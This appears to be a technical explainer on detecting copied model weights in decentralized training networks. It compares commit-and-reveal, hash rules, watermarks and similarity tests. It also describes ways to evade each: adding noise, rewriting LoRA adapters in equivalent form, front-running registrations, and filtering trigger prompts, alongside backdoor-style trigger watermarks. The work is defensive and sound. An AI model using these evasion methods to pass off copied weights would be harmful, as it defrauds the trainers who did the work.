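# Detecting stolen model weights in decentralized training: watermarks, commit-and-reveal, proof-of-learning and zero-knowledge proofs

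## How weights are shared and stolen in decentralized training

In decentralized training, parties that do not trust one another train machine-learning models on their own computers, connected over the internet. Each computer is called a node. Some nodes train, while others, called verifiers, judge the results, and many networks pay for good work in a cryptocurrency. The nodes produce and exchange weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. A large language model has billions of them. Because weights are stored in an ordinary file, a node can copy in minutes what may have taken another node weeks to compute, then hand in the copy and collect the pay for that work.

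Four defences are meant to detect stolen weights. A watermark is a signal that the owner puts into the weights. Commit-and-reveal establishes who registered the weights first, proof-of-learning relies on a record of the training, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden weights is true. How well each defence works depends on who can read the weights and when.

Several of the examples below come from Bittensor, a network that pays its participants in its own currency, TAO. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each a separate market for one AI task with up to 256 participants. "Miners" do the task and "validators" score them. Each group receives 41% of a subnet's newly issued currency, and the subnet's owner takes the remaining 18%. (Bittensor also has a problem that it calls "weight copying",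 but Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* uses the term for validators who copy one another's scores, which has nothing to do with model weights.)

### Loss, adapters, hashes, signatures and ledgers

Networks usually grade a model by its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts. The standard loss for a language model is cross-entropy, H = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | xₜ), where T is the number of predictions and P(yₜ | xₜ) is the probability the model gave to the piece of text yₜ that actually followed the text xₜ. Many projects instead report perplexity, e^H, which is also better when lower. A model that gives every correct continuation a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. A stolen model has exactly the same loss as the original, so loss can't show who trained it.

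Few nodes can retrain all of a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition, the adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d), and the model computes with W + BA, up to a constant scaling factor. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the addition has 65,536 numbers, while W has 16.8 million. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model this way in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI. Their adapter took up about 10 MB and the full model about 14 GB. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the adapter arrives in under a second and the full model in about 19 minutes. Small nodes are therefore most likely to trade adapters, which are also the easiest thing to steal.

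A hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with that digest. Changing even one weight gives an unrelated digest, so comparing digests can identify an exact copy of a file but not a lightly altered one.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This proves that the keyholder signed the file, but a thief can use their own key to produce an equally valid signature on a stolen file.

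A shared ledger is a list of entries in a fixed order that many nodes maintain together and no single node can rewrite. It is usually a blockchain, which links batches of entries cryptographically. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes a ledger that records staking (the deposits that participants lock up), rewards and performance. Weights are much too large for such a ledger, but a digest of them fits easily. A signed digest on the ledger shows that the holder of a particular key knew a file's digest by a certain time. It serves as a commitment, discussed in the section on commit-and-reveal.

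### Competitions

In a competition, each node trains alone and submits a finished model or adapter for a reward. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes one such contest on Bittensor's Subnet 9, which the company Macrocosmos runs. A miner trained a language model and uploaded it to a public repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The miner then wrote the repository's address and the model's hash to the ledger. Validators downloaded the models and computed their losses on random samples of a large public dataset. The best model earned more than 95% of the miners' pay.

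Every competitor could read a model's weights as soon as a miner uploaded them. Without another rule, a miner could have downloaded the leading model, changed a few numbers and submitted the result as new. Subnet 9 therefore required a later model to improve on an earlier one's loss by at least 0.5%. For example, if the leading model had a perplexity of 10, a new model needed 9.95 or less.

That makes a lightly altered copy unprofitable, but it doesn't identify it as a copy, and someone who trains the copy a little further may clear the threshold. Macrocosmos calls this "rebasing" and designed the Subnet 9 contest to encourage it, so that miners would build on the best model so far. Some miners may not welcome this, and Macrocosmos lists two known tricks for rescaling weights so that a model still answers almost normally but fails when somebody else tries to train it further. Whether reuse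 counts as theft depends on the rules of the contest, so no technical test can settle that question.

FLock, another blockchain network, runs a similar contest called AI Arena. According to its documentation, *Introduction to FLock.io*, training nodes lock up a deposit, fine-tune a model, upload it to their own Hugging Face repositories and submit it for scoring. Validators with slow connections can choose to judge only LoRA submissions, which are 10 to 500 MiB, while full models exceed 10 GiB. The documentation lists free riders, who submit models without training, as a form of attack, and one remedy is to pay only the top-ranked nodes. This should work against random weights but does little against a copy of the best submission, since the copy will rank near the top.

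If an owner uploads model weights before registering their digest on the ledger, a competitor who watches the repositories can download the file and register the digest first. The ledger will then show the competitor's registration as the earlier one, even though the weights came from the owner.

### Joint training

In joint training, the nodes build one model together. One way to do this is data parallelism, where every node holds the complete model, trains it on different data and shares the changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe using this method to train a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with participants who could join and leave freely.

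All nodes start each round with the same weights θ. Node r trains for 30 steps on its assigned data, which gives it new weights θᵣ, and computes the difference Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. It keeps the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries in Δᵣ and rounds them to 2 bits each, which makes the update more than 146 times smaller. The node uploads this update to its own online storage. A validator then selects which updates to use. Every node downloads the selected updates and subtracts their average, multiplied by a step size, from θ, so all nodes end the round with the same new model.

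Every participant has the whole current model after each round and could pass it on. Participants can also read each other's individual updates. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, explains that each node posts the read credentials for its storage to a blockchain so that the other nodes and the reward mechanism can fetch its updates. A node could skip the training, fetch another node's update and submit it as its own.

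Gauntlet, the reward system for this run, includes a check for copied updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's first use, in training a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The validator measures how far an update lowers the loss on the data assigned to its sender, and how far on other data. An honest update should help more on the sender's own data. If it helps more on the other data, the sender gets a negative score. The validator tests only a sample of the nodes on a small amount of data, which limits the computation needed but means that a copied update can go undetected in a given round. The check doesn't establish who owns the finished model. That hardly matters in this project, because the developers publish the intermediate and final weights under an open licence, so only credit for the work can be stolen.

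### Re-submission, leaks and extraction

These arrangements allow two kinds of theft. In a re-submission, a participant submits another's weights, changed or unchanged, as its own work. The victim is the node that did the training, and a verifier within the network can examine both files. In a leak, a participant gives someone outside the network weights that it received. The network's rules and ledger do not cover the outsider, who may offer the model as a paid service without releasing the file. The owner then has to recognise the model from its answers alone, and may also want to know which participant leaked it.

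In an extraction attack, the attacker sends a deployed model many queries and trains a new model to imitate the answers. Lui and colleagues place extraction after training, when a model is in use, and treat the re-uploading of stolen or barely altered adapters as a threat during training. The comparison here excludes extraction because the attacker trains the new model's weights, so there is no copied file to find.

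### Preventing theft by splitting the model

Detection happens after somebody has taken the weights. A network can also try to keep any participant from ever having all of them by giving each node only a few of the model's layers, a group called a stage. Data passes from one stage to the next, and several nodes hold copies of each stage.

Splitting a model among miners doesn't by itself keep its weights secret. Subnet 9 replaced its contest with a split design called IOTA. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* explains that the old contest required every miner to fit an entire model on its own hardware, and that winner-takes-all pay encouraged miners to hold back good models. It doesn't give secrecy as a reason for the change. In the design described in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), miners who work on the same layer share their full,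 uncompressed weights at each complete synchronization, newcomers copy that state, and the data that participants create goes to a globally accessible database.

Even in a more closed network, an attacker can repeatedly leave, rejoin under a new name and receive a different stage until they have every stage. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, estimate the chance of success within T time steps at roughly (pRT)^S, where p is the attacker's share of the nodes, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. The attack becomes likely once T approaches 1/(pR). If the attacker controls 1% of the nodes and each stage has ten copies, that is about ten time steps, far fewer than it takes to train a large model.

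The proposed remedy is to make stages from different times incompatible. In the simplest case, one stage ends with a weight matrix V and the next begins with a matrix U, so that only the product VU affects the result. Periodically, the node holding the first stage draws a random invertible matrix T and shares it with the node holding the second. The first node replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. Since VT·T⁻¹U = VU, the model's output does not change. If a thief saved the first stage last week and the second today, the two would not work together, because the second includes a week of transforms that the first lacks.

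Long and colleagues assembled a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from mismatched layers. It performed about as badly as a randomly initialized one, with a perplexity above 60,000. Further training lowered the perplexity to 20, but took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach 20 from scratch. Changing the weights every 30 seconds while the model was in use added about 3% to response time and 10% to memory use. During training, changing them every 100 steps added 1.6% to the training time.

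These figures are encouraging, but they come from experiments that simulated the network on a single machine. An attacker who could get the same input processed at both times could solve for the missing transforms, though Long and colleagues consider this impractical to arrange and easy to block. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which proposed such models, required extraction to take more computing than training from scratch, and the 60% figure falls short of that.

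A split model has also been trained in a public run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters in seven stages, over 40 days. Each of the 330 contributor nodes held a single stage, but the operator, Pluralis Research, used its own nodes to do the averaging within each stage and save the checkpoints. *Agora* states that the run "was not decentralized" and presents the changing transforms as an extension of its approach. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, so a node that left and came back would not stand out.

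None of this is available in a competition, because the trainer has the whole model by definition and the validators in the contests above download it to score it. That leaves detection, as in any joint run that gives every node a full copy.

### Seven test cases

The sections on the individual defences use the same seven cases. In each, an owner or a supposed owner accuses a suspect, and a verifier has to decide.

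1. **Exact copy.** The suspect submits the owner's file unchanged. Comparing hashes is enough to find the match, though not to tell who copied whom.
2. **Copy with small changes.** The suspect rounds the weights, adds a little noise or rewrites them in an equivalent form. With a LoRA adapter the last is easy: for any invertible matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A changes practically every number in the file and leaves the product BA, and so the model's behaviour, as it was.
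3. **Copy trained further.** The suspect continues training from the owner's weights. The result may be better than the original and contains some real work. The case assumes rules that forbid such reuse.
4. **Copy taken before the owner registers it.** The suspect gets hold of the weights early and has the older entry on the ledger.
5. **Leak outside the network.** A participant with legitimate access passes the weights to an outsider, who may offer only answers and no file.
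6. **Honest model trained independently on similar data.** Nobody copied anything, but the two models behave alike. Two adapters for the same base model also share every weight of that base.
7. **False accusation.** Someone who owns nothing claims an honest node's model, perhaps with evidence made up afterwards.

A verifier should find theft in the first five cases but not in the last two. In case 4, finding a copy is not enough, because a verifier who trusts the older entry will blame the owner for the theft.

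### Five measures of comparison

Lui and colleagues compared the four defences experimentally on five measures, and the same five serve here, with one addition to the first.

A defence's detection rate is the share of thefts it finds, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest models it wrongly flags. False alarms matter more as a network grows. A contest with 200 submissions has 19,900 pairs to compare, so a test that errs on 1% of honest pairs would produce about 199 false accusations even if nobody in the contest had stolen a model.

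Utility loss is the drop in model quality that the defence causes, usually visible as a higher loss on unseen text. Computation is the extra work of setting up the defence and producing the evidence, mostly done by the trainer. Storage is the extra data that somebody has to keep, from a digest of a few dozen bytes to a series of checkpoints, each possibly as large as the model.

Verification overhead is the time, hardware and downloads a verifier needs to check one claim. A trainer sets up its defence once per model, but a verifier needs these resources again for every submission it judges. This overhead may determine whether a small node can act as a verifier.

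## Commit-and-reveal: who had the weights first

When a verifier finds the same weights under two names, the files don't show who had them first. A ledger can show this, but only if the trainer registers the weights before anyone else can read them. In commit-and-reveal, the trainer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and publishes the weights later.

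### How the protocol works

A commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about the weights from it, and binding, meaning the trainer can't later open it to different weights. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation that develops Bittensor, defines a commitment as binding if any algorithm that runs for at most time τ has a probability of at most ε of finding two different contents with the same commitment.

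For a model, the protocol has five steps:

1. The trainer finishes the weights w, draws a long random number r, called a salt, and computes C = H(w ‖ r ‖ pk). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, pk is the trainer's public key, and ‖ means joining the data end to end.
2. The trainer signs C and sends it to the ledger before a deadline T₁. The ledger records these 32 bytes and their position in time.
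3. After T₁, the network accepts no more commitments for this round.
4. Before a second deadline, T₂, the trainer reveals w and r. Since the ledger can't hold the weights, the trainer uploads them to a file host and puts only the address and the salt on the ledger.
5. Anyone can now download w and recompute the hash. The submission is valid if the result equals C and pk is the key that signed C.

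Opentensor uses the same two deadlines for the scores that Bittensor's validators submit. If a validator misses a deadline or reveals scores that don't match the commitment, the ledger keeps the previous round's scores. A training contest would more naturally drop a late or mismatched entry.

Competitors can't read the weights until it is too late to submit them in the same round. They can submit a copy in the next round, but their commitment will be newer than the trainer's. The salt and the key make two commitments to the same file look unrelated, so a verifier can't find duplicates by comparing commitments. It has to wait for the reveal, compute the plain digest H(w) of every file, and check which of two matching files has the older commitment.

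### Why the salt and the key belong inside the hash

The salt protects content that an observer could guess. If a validator commits to a whole-number score from 0 to 100 by publishing its unsalted hash, an observer can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. Opentensor also points out that without a salt, a validator who gives the same scores twice publishes the same commitment twice. A copier who kept the old commitments and reveals can then look up the new scores immediately.

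The salt matters less when the trainer commits to a newly trained adapter, because nobody can guess its millions of numbers. It still matters when others may already have the file, such as a public model or last week's entry, because they could recognise its unsalted hash. A 32-byte salt prevents this with almost no overhead.

If the hash doesn't include the committer's key, a thief can claim weights he has never seen. Suppose Alice publishes C = H(w ‖ r). Bob copies C from the ledger, signs it with his own key and submits it before the deadline. When Alice reveals w and r, Bob reveals the same values, and both openings are correct. On a ledger that processes entries with higher fees first, Bob might get his copy recorded before Alice's original. Signing C doesn't protect Alice, because Bob can replace her signature with his own.

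If the hash includes Alice's key, a verifier checking Bob's claim computes H(w ‖ r ‖ Bob's key), which doesn't equal C. Bob can't make a valid commitment of his own until he has the weights, and by then the deadline has passed.

### Merkle trees and commitments that follow training

A single digest covers the whole file, so a verifier must download all of it to check any part. A Merkle tree avoids this. The trainer splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until one remains. This digest, called the root, is the commitment. To prove that a block belongs to the file, the trainer supplies the block and one neighbouring digest from each level below the root, and the verifier recomputes the root from them.

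A 14 GB model has about 14,000 blocks of 1 MB, which gives a tree of 14 levels. The proof for one block is then 14 digests, or 448 bytes, plus the block itself. (If the other blocks have to stay secret, each block needs its own salt.)

When one block changes, the trainer recomputes that block's digest and the 14 above it. But a training step usually changes nearly all the weights, so the trainer would have to rebuild the whole tree after each step.

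Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning*, propose a commitment that a trainer can update without rebuilding it. The l = 2ⁿ weights define a polynomial f in n variables, which returns a weight when given the n binary digits of that weight's position. The commitment is C = g^(f(A)), where g is a fixed element of a mathematical group and A is a secret random point. The value f(A) = Σ wₖYₖ(A) is the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by its own coefficient Yₖ(A). If weight i changes by ξ, the trainer therefore multiplies C by g^(ξYᵢ(A)), which can be computed from the published value g^(Yᵢ(A)) without using the other weights.

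The proofs for individual weights form a binary tree. The trainer splits f into f₀ and f₁, which cover the two halves of the list, commits to the difference f₁ − f₀, and repeats this on each half until only single weights remain. The n commitments on the path down to a weight are its proof, so a change to one weight affects only n nodes. Each worker also raises the elements of its proofs to a secret power θ, which serves as its identity key. Verifiers check this against a matching public key. A thief who copies the proof can't replace θ with another key, so swapping signatures fails here too.

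Xie and colleagues timed the scheme with n = 30, which has room for about 1.07 billion weights. For 1,024 changes, updating the commitment took 0.02 to 4.93 seconds and updating all the proofs took 0.03 to 12.79 seconds, depending on how many proofs they combined. Updating the proofs therefore took about 0.03 to 12.5 milliseconds per change. A 10 MB adapter holds about 5 million 2-byte numbers. If the time grows in proportion to the number of changes, updating the proofs after all of these numbers change would take between 2.5 minutes and 17 hours, whereas rehashing the file takes well under a second. The scheme looks useful where few weights change, or where a verifier wants to check individual weights, but not for following ordinary training.

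Xie and colleagues also present it as evidence that a worker did the training correctly, which seems too strong. The verification equation only checks that a revealed number is at a certain position in the committed list, and a worker who copied the whole list could pass. The scheme also requires that nobody keeps the secret point A, since anyone who knows it can open the commitment to different weights.

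### First-committer rules on Bittensor

The contests on Bittensor have used simpler registration rules. In Subnet 9's pretraining contest, miners registered a plain hash of their model. According to the July 2025 rules in Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9*, they uploaded the model before registering it. Registration therefore committed a miner to specific weights but did not hide them, so a competitor could try to register the file before its owner did.

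The contest relied more on its 0.5% improvement threshold. In August 2024, Macrocosmos opened a parallel contest with a threshold of 0.1% and planned another whose threshold would shrink over time, partly to discourage miners from holding back better models. A lower threshold also makes it easier to win by copying a model and training it a little more. These rules no longer apply because IOTA has replaced the contest, which Macrocosmos' *Why IOTA is different* calls the subnet's "legacy design".

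Distil, on Bittensor's Subnet 97, has more explicit rules against copying. Miners train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the miner with the best student receives all the miners' pay. A miner uploads the student to a public Hugging Face repository and records the address on the ledger. Each key allows only one registration, which is permanent. Validators compute the SHA-256 digest of every model's weights. If two digests match, the model registered first "owns the hash" and the validators disqualify the other. They also disqualify a model if its files change after registration.

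A second test looks for copies with small changes. At each position in a text, the validator measures how far the student's predicted probabilities Q are from the teacher's probabilities P, using the KL divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero if the two agree completely. The values for all positions form a vector, and the validator compares the vectors a and b of two students by their cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 if one vector is a multiple of the other. According to the March 2026 version of unarbos' *Distil*, the project's public description of its code, a similarity above 0.9999 on the first two prompts marked a model as a functional copy.

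By June 2026, several of these rules had changed. The first-committer rule for identical files remained, but the later version of unarbos' *Distil* gives a similarity threshold of 0.99999. The validator also records a fingerprint of each student's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, and applies the same threshold when comparing fingerprints. In March, validators blacklisted copies permanently, but by June a disqualification covered only that registration, and the miner could try again with a new key. A new model also had to beat the leader by 5% on a combined score, compared with 1% on KL divergence in March.

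Raising the similarity threshold from 0.9999 to 0.99999 makes the test more lenient. Two vectors of equal length differ by about 1.4% of that length at the old threshold and about 0.45% at the new one. A thief can now escape detection with less than a third of the change needed before, but honest models are also less likely to trigger the test. This second effect matters because honest students may resemble one another quite closely, since text that is hard for one student to predict is probably hard for the others.

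Distil's registration has the same gap as Subnet 9's. Distil's *How It Works* tells miners to upload the model to a public repository before registering it. If somebody else registers the file in between, the rule treats that person as the owner and the trainer as a copier. Under the March rules, the trainer's model would have gone on the permanent blacklist. Registering a hidden commitment before the upload would close the gap if the network counted that commitment as the registration.

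### Bittensor's own "commit reveal"

Bittensor also has a feature called Commit Reveal, which hides validators' scores to counter the "weight copying" mentioned earlier (Bittensor, *Commit Reveal*, 2025). Bittensor calls these scores "weights", but they are not model parameters.

The feature uses time-lock encryption, which makes data unreadable until a chosen time. It relies on Drand, a decentralized network that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. Each value supplies the key to data locked to that moment. When a validator submits scores, the software encrypts them automatically, and the chain decrypts them after a delay that the subnet's owner sets. The default delay is one scoring period, typically 361 blocks. The feature is off unless the owner turns it on.

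In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their scores themselves, so they could wait for others to reveal first and then withhold their own scores if revealing would hurt them. Automatic decryption removes that option. A model contest with manual reveals would have a similar weakness, since a miner could commit to several models, see what others reveal and then open only the most useful commitment. To prevent this, the network could have miners upload encrypted weights and time-lock only the short decryption key.

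The delay protects scores because old scores lose their value. Bittensor warns that copying still works on subnets where scores hardly change. Finished model weights don't lose value this way, since a copy made next week performs just as well as the original. For weights, the useful part is the date of the commitment, and the delay matters only within the round.

Updates in joint training are more like scores, because an update computed for one round is much less useful once the shared model has changed. A commit step in every round could therefore stop nodes from submitting one another's updates, but every node would have to wait for the reveal before continuing.

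### A simulation with copied proposals

Lui and colleagues simulated commit-and-reveal on task proposals, which are requests for a network to train a model, and not on weights. On many blockchains, anyone can see an entry before it is recorded, so an attacker can copy a proposal and pay a higher fee to have the copy recorded first. This is called front-running.

The simulated blockchain added a block every second and gave priority to higher fees. Some attackers copied proposals directly, some altered them slightly to avoid duplicate detection, and others tried to predict when the reveal would happen. Lui and colleagues ran 3,000 proposals for each setting with three random seeds.

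| Protection | Copies that came first | Copies that earned the reward | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 4.4% | 1.07 s |
| Commit-and-reveal | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s |
| Deposit required | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.02 s |
| Community review | 8.3% | 0.2% | 16.76 s |

Commit-and-reveal eliminated front-running but more than quadrupled the delay. Requiring a deposit added no delay but didn't stop all copying. Community review was slow and let even more copies arrive before the originals, though reviewers then denied rewards to nearly all of them.

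The zero is not very surprising, because an attacker can't copy a proposal that nobody can read yet. The same reasoning applies to weights, but the figures don't carry over. The 4.4% depends on the simulated fees and network delays. The extra 3.5 seconds applies to short messages, while a 14 GB model may take many minutes to upload, so the reveal period would have to be much longer. (The side-by-side test of the four defences includes the cost that Lui and colleagues measured for a stolen adapter.)

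### The seven cases

An **exact copy** (case 1) is easy to catch. After the reveal, the digests match, and the older commitment identifies the owner if the owner registered first. But the rule only establishes who registered a file first, not who made it. If two miners each submit the same public model unchanged, validators will treat the second as a copier of the first.

**A copy with small changes** (case 2) gets past the hash check because changing even one number changes the digest. If the verifier hashes the file in blocks, nearly all of them will still match. But the thief can prevent any block from matching by adding a little noise to every weight or rewriting a LoRA adapter in an equivalent form. An output test such as Distil's should still catch these copies because they behave almost exactly like the original.

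The thief can respond by adding more noise until the similarity falls below the threshold. This is unlikely to earn a reward when only the winner is rewarded, because noise usually makes a model worse and the copy has to beat the original by a margin. It could earn one in a network that also rewards lower ranks. The test also requires the verifier to run the models, which takes far more computation than hashing a file.

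**A copy trained further** (case 3) will probably fall below a threshold of 0.99999. Distil doesn't forbid such reuse, and its example training script has an option for starting from a model on the leaderboard. A network that forbids it would need a more tolerant test. One such test, FNF, compares patterns of neuron activity on a few inputs. In an abstract carried by ScienceToStartup, a website that lists research papers, its developers report that models with a common origin remain recognisably similar after fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights) or reordering the weights.

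A tolerant test can wrongly flag honest models (case 6). If two miners independently fine-tune the same public model, their models have a common origin even though neither miner copied the other. A test that recognises common origin would flag the pair, and the miner who committed later would then be mistaken for a thief.

Two models can look related even when they don't share base weights. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examined which models in a catalogue of 1,159 were most similar to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue, but 28.1% of the closest neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen weights and 20.4% of the closest neighbours of those built on NVIDIA's own weights. Cisco describes the results as consistent with the documented ancestry but "not an independent reconstruction of causal training history". These comparisons are much looser than Distil's,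 so they don't give a false alarm rate for its test, but they do suggest that a network should set its threshold using honest models with the same starting point and similar training data.

If the thief registers first (case 4), commit-and-reveal gives the wrong answer. The owner can best prevent this by waiting until the ledger has recorded the commitment before sharing the weights. That doesn't help if the thief has broken into the training machine, so the owner can also commit to checkpoints throughout the run. A thief who obtains only the final weights can't produce commitments from the previous weeks. Hourly commitments over 30 days produce 720 digests, or about 23 KB.

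Someone who had access from the start could register the same early checkpoints, and a verifier still has to establish that the checkpoints led to the final model, which requires proof-of-learning. Early commitments also help only if the network's rules count them. Distil allows one registration per key and gives ownership to whoever registered the final file first, so a series of older checkpoints would not change the outcome.

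**A false accusation** (case 7) usually fails under a strict hash rule, because the accuser can't backdate a ledger entry or commit to a file they don't have. It can succeed if the honest node published its model without registering it, because the accuser can then register the published file.

Similarity tests make false accusations easier, because someone could register many variants of a popular public model and later claim that other people's fine-tuned versions are copies. Opentensor describes a comparable abuse, in which a validator could briefly report a wide range of scores to make everyone else look like a copier. It also notes that an honest validator with a slow connection may look like a copier because its scores always arrive later. A registration fee makes registering many variants more expensive, but doesn't help the honest validator with a slow connection.

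Commit-and-reveal does little against **a leak outside the network** (case 5). If the leaked file turns up unchanged, the owner can open the old commitment to show that they had it earlier. But if the outsider sells only the model's answers, the owner has no file to hash. Distil's output test doesn't help much either, because it needs the model's probabilities or internal activations, and a paid service may return only text.

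## Watermarking: whose mark is in the weights

A watermark is part of a model's weights, so it is copied along with them. It can help an owner recognise weights that a thief has altered or put behind a paid service, which a ledger entry can't do because it is separate from the model. The owner trains the model to carry a signal, keeps the key to that signal secret, and later uses the key to look for the signal in a suspect's model. This is simplest when one owner controls the whole training run, as in a competition.

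Some watermarks are bits written into the weights, and a verifier needs the model file to read them. Others are prearranged answers to secret inputs called trigger prompts, and a verifier can check them by querying the model.

### Bits in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the weight-embedded kind, using a network that classifies small images. Their method has four steps:

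1. The owner picks a message b of T bits, for example 256, and a secret key X, a table of random numbers with T rows and M columns.
2. The owner picks one layer and averages its weights across the layer's filters (the parallel pattern detectors that make it up). This gives a list w of M numbers. Anyone can reorder the filters without changing the model's answers, and averaging makes the mark independent of that order.
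3. The owner trains the network to minimise E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w). E₀ is the ordinary training loss, λ sets the strength of the mark, and E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
4. To read bit j, a verifier with the key computes Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

E_R is large when a sum has the wrong sign for its bit, so training moves the weights until the signs match the message's bits. Each bit depends on all M numbers, so no single weight has to change much.

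The network misclassified 8.04% of test images without a mark and 7.97% with one, a difference probably due to chance. Uchida and colleagues say the mark does so little harm because a big network has many almost equally good solutions, some of which happen to carry the message. Writing the bits into a finished network without retraining it on the task raised the error to 10.57% by the time every bit was readable. The message should also have fewer bits than w has numbers (576 in the smallest layer tested).

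Later tests include an older language model, GPT-2. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) put 256-bit marks into two sizes of it while fine-tuning with LoRA. The smaller model's BLEU score, which measures how closely generated text matches reference text, went from 69.36 to 69.59, and the larger model's went from 68.70 to 67.73. Watermarking can reduce performance more than this. Lui and colleagues measured a loss (lower is better) of 1.924 with a watermark and 1.710 without one, a result examined in the side-by-side test of the four defences.

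### Prearranged answers

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the trigger method, which also used image classifiers. The owner collects images unlike the ordinary training data, gives each a random wrong label, and trains the model on them until it gives those labels. A model trained independently is unlikely to make the same mistakes, so a verifier sends the images to the suspect's model and counts how many of the chosen labels it returns.

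For a language model, the owner fine-tunes on secret pairs of prompts and responses. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes several refinements, such as triggers that resemble ordinary text and methods that tie the trigger more tightly to its response. (The survey and some other works call embedded pairs "fingerprints". Here a fingerprint is only a feature that a model has without anybody embedding it.)

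The verifier doesn't need the weights file, but the suspect controls what happens to the queries. A service can filter out strange prompts or surround every prompt with its own instructions, and the survey lists both among the main threats to these marks. Each check also reveals a trigger to the suspect, who can block it next time. An owner therefore needs a supply of triggers and should use them sparingly, or else prove the mark is present without revealing the trigger, using a zero-knowledge proof.

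### What adapters change

A thief who steals a full model usually has to run it more or less as it is, but adapters are easier to recombine. Given a base matrix W and adapters B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, a user can add both adapters to get W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, or subtract one to get W − B₁A₁, which people do to make a model unlearn a skill. The user can then merge the result into a single matrix and discard the adapter files.

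These operations affect the two kinds of mark differently. If an owner writes bits into B or A alone, rewriting the adapter in an equivalent form can scramble them, so it is better to write them into the product BA. A verifier who has the public base can recover BA from a merged model by subtracting W, apart from rounding errors. Scaling the adapter up or down leaves the sign of every sum unchanged. Subtracting the adapter reverses every sign, so all the bits come out wrong. Getting all 64 bits wrong by chance is as unlikely as getting all 64 right, so the verifier only has to test for the reversed message too. Adding other adapters is harder to handle because their contributions mix with the owner's in every sum.

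Trigger marks have no such symmetry. Lv, Xiahou and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRAGuard* that an ordinary trigger mark almost never worked when the marked adapter was subtracted, and that it became much less reliable when that adapter was combined with five others.

LoRAGuard uses a "Yang" trigger, which works when somebody adds the adapter to a model, and a "Yin" trigger, which works when somebody subtracts it. The owner trains a small watermark adapter for each trigger, then adds the Yang adapter to the real one and subtracts the Yin adapter from it. If a thief subtracts the combined adapter, the Yin part becomes positive and its trigger works.

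To make the marks work alongside other adapters, the owner trains them on a base model that already carries unrelated "shadow" adapters. The training switches some of these off at random so that the mark doesn't depend on particular ones. If nobody has yet published adapters for a new base model, the owner can fill the shadow adapters with random numbers that have a realistic spread.

Lv and colleagues tested this on a sentiment classifier built from the language model Flan-T5-large. The word "rdc" in a review was meant to produce the answer "negative" after addition, and "tfv" was meant to produce "positive" after subtraction. With three unrelated adapters also included, both marks worked 100% of the time. Accuracy on the real task fell by 0.95 percentage points with downloaded shadow adapters and rose by 0.39 with random ones. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the marks worked 97%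 to 100% of the time, and image quality got slightly worse on a standard measure.

With nine other adapters mixed in, one mark still worked every time and the other worked 68% of the time. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing, so a thief would gain little from such a mixture.

Adapters can be added together, so an owner doesn't have to train a new mark for each one. *LoRA-Key* (2026) describes a reusable watermark adapter for image generators that carries the owner's registered message. The owner combines it with every adapter before release, and a private decoder then recovers the message from generated images. This would suit a small node that publishes many adapters.

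### How many matching bits are enough

Suppose a verifier reads a 64-bit mark from the model of an honest trainer who has never seen the key. If the owner drew every number in X from a normal distribution centred on zero, each sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the sums are independent. This holds for any weights the honest model has, as long as the owner chose the key without reference to them. The number of matching bits therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in 64 fair coin tosses. The chance of at least k matches is the sum of C(64, i) for i from k to 64, divided by 2⁶⁴, where C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 64.

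An honest model has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of matching at least 48 bits, or 75%, of a registered mark. A network that tests 1,000 submissions against 1,000 registered marks makes a million comparisons, so it should expect about 38 false matches even if every submission is honest.

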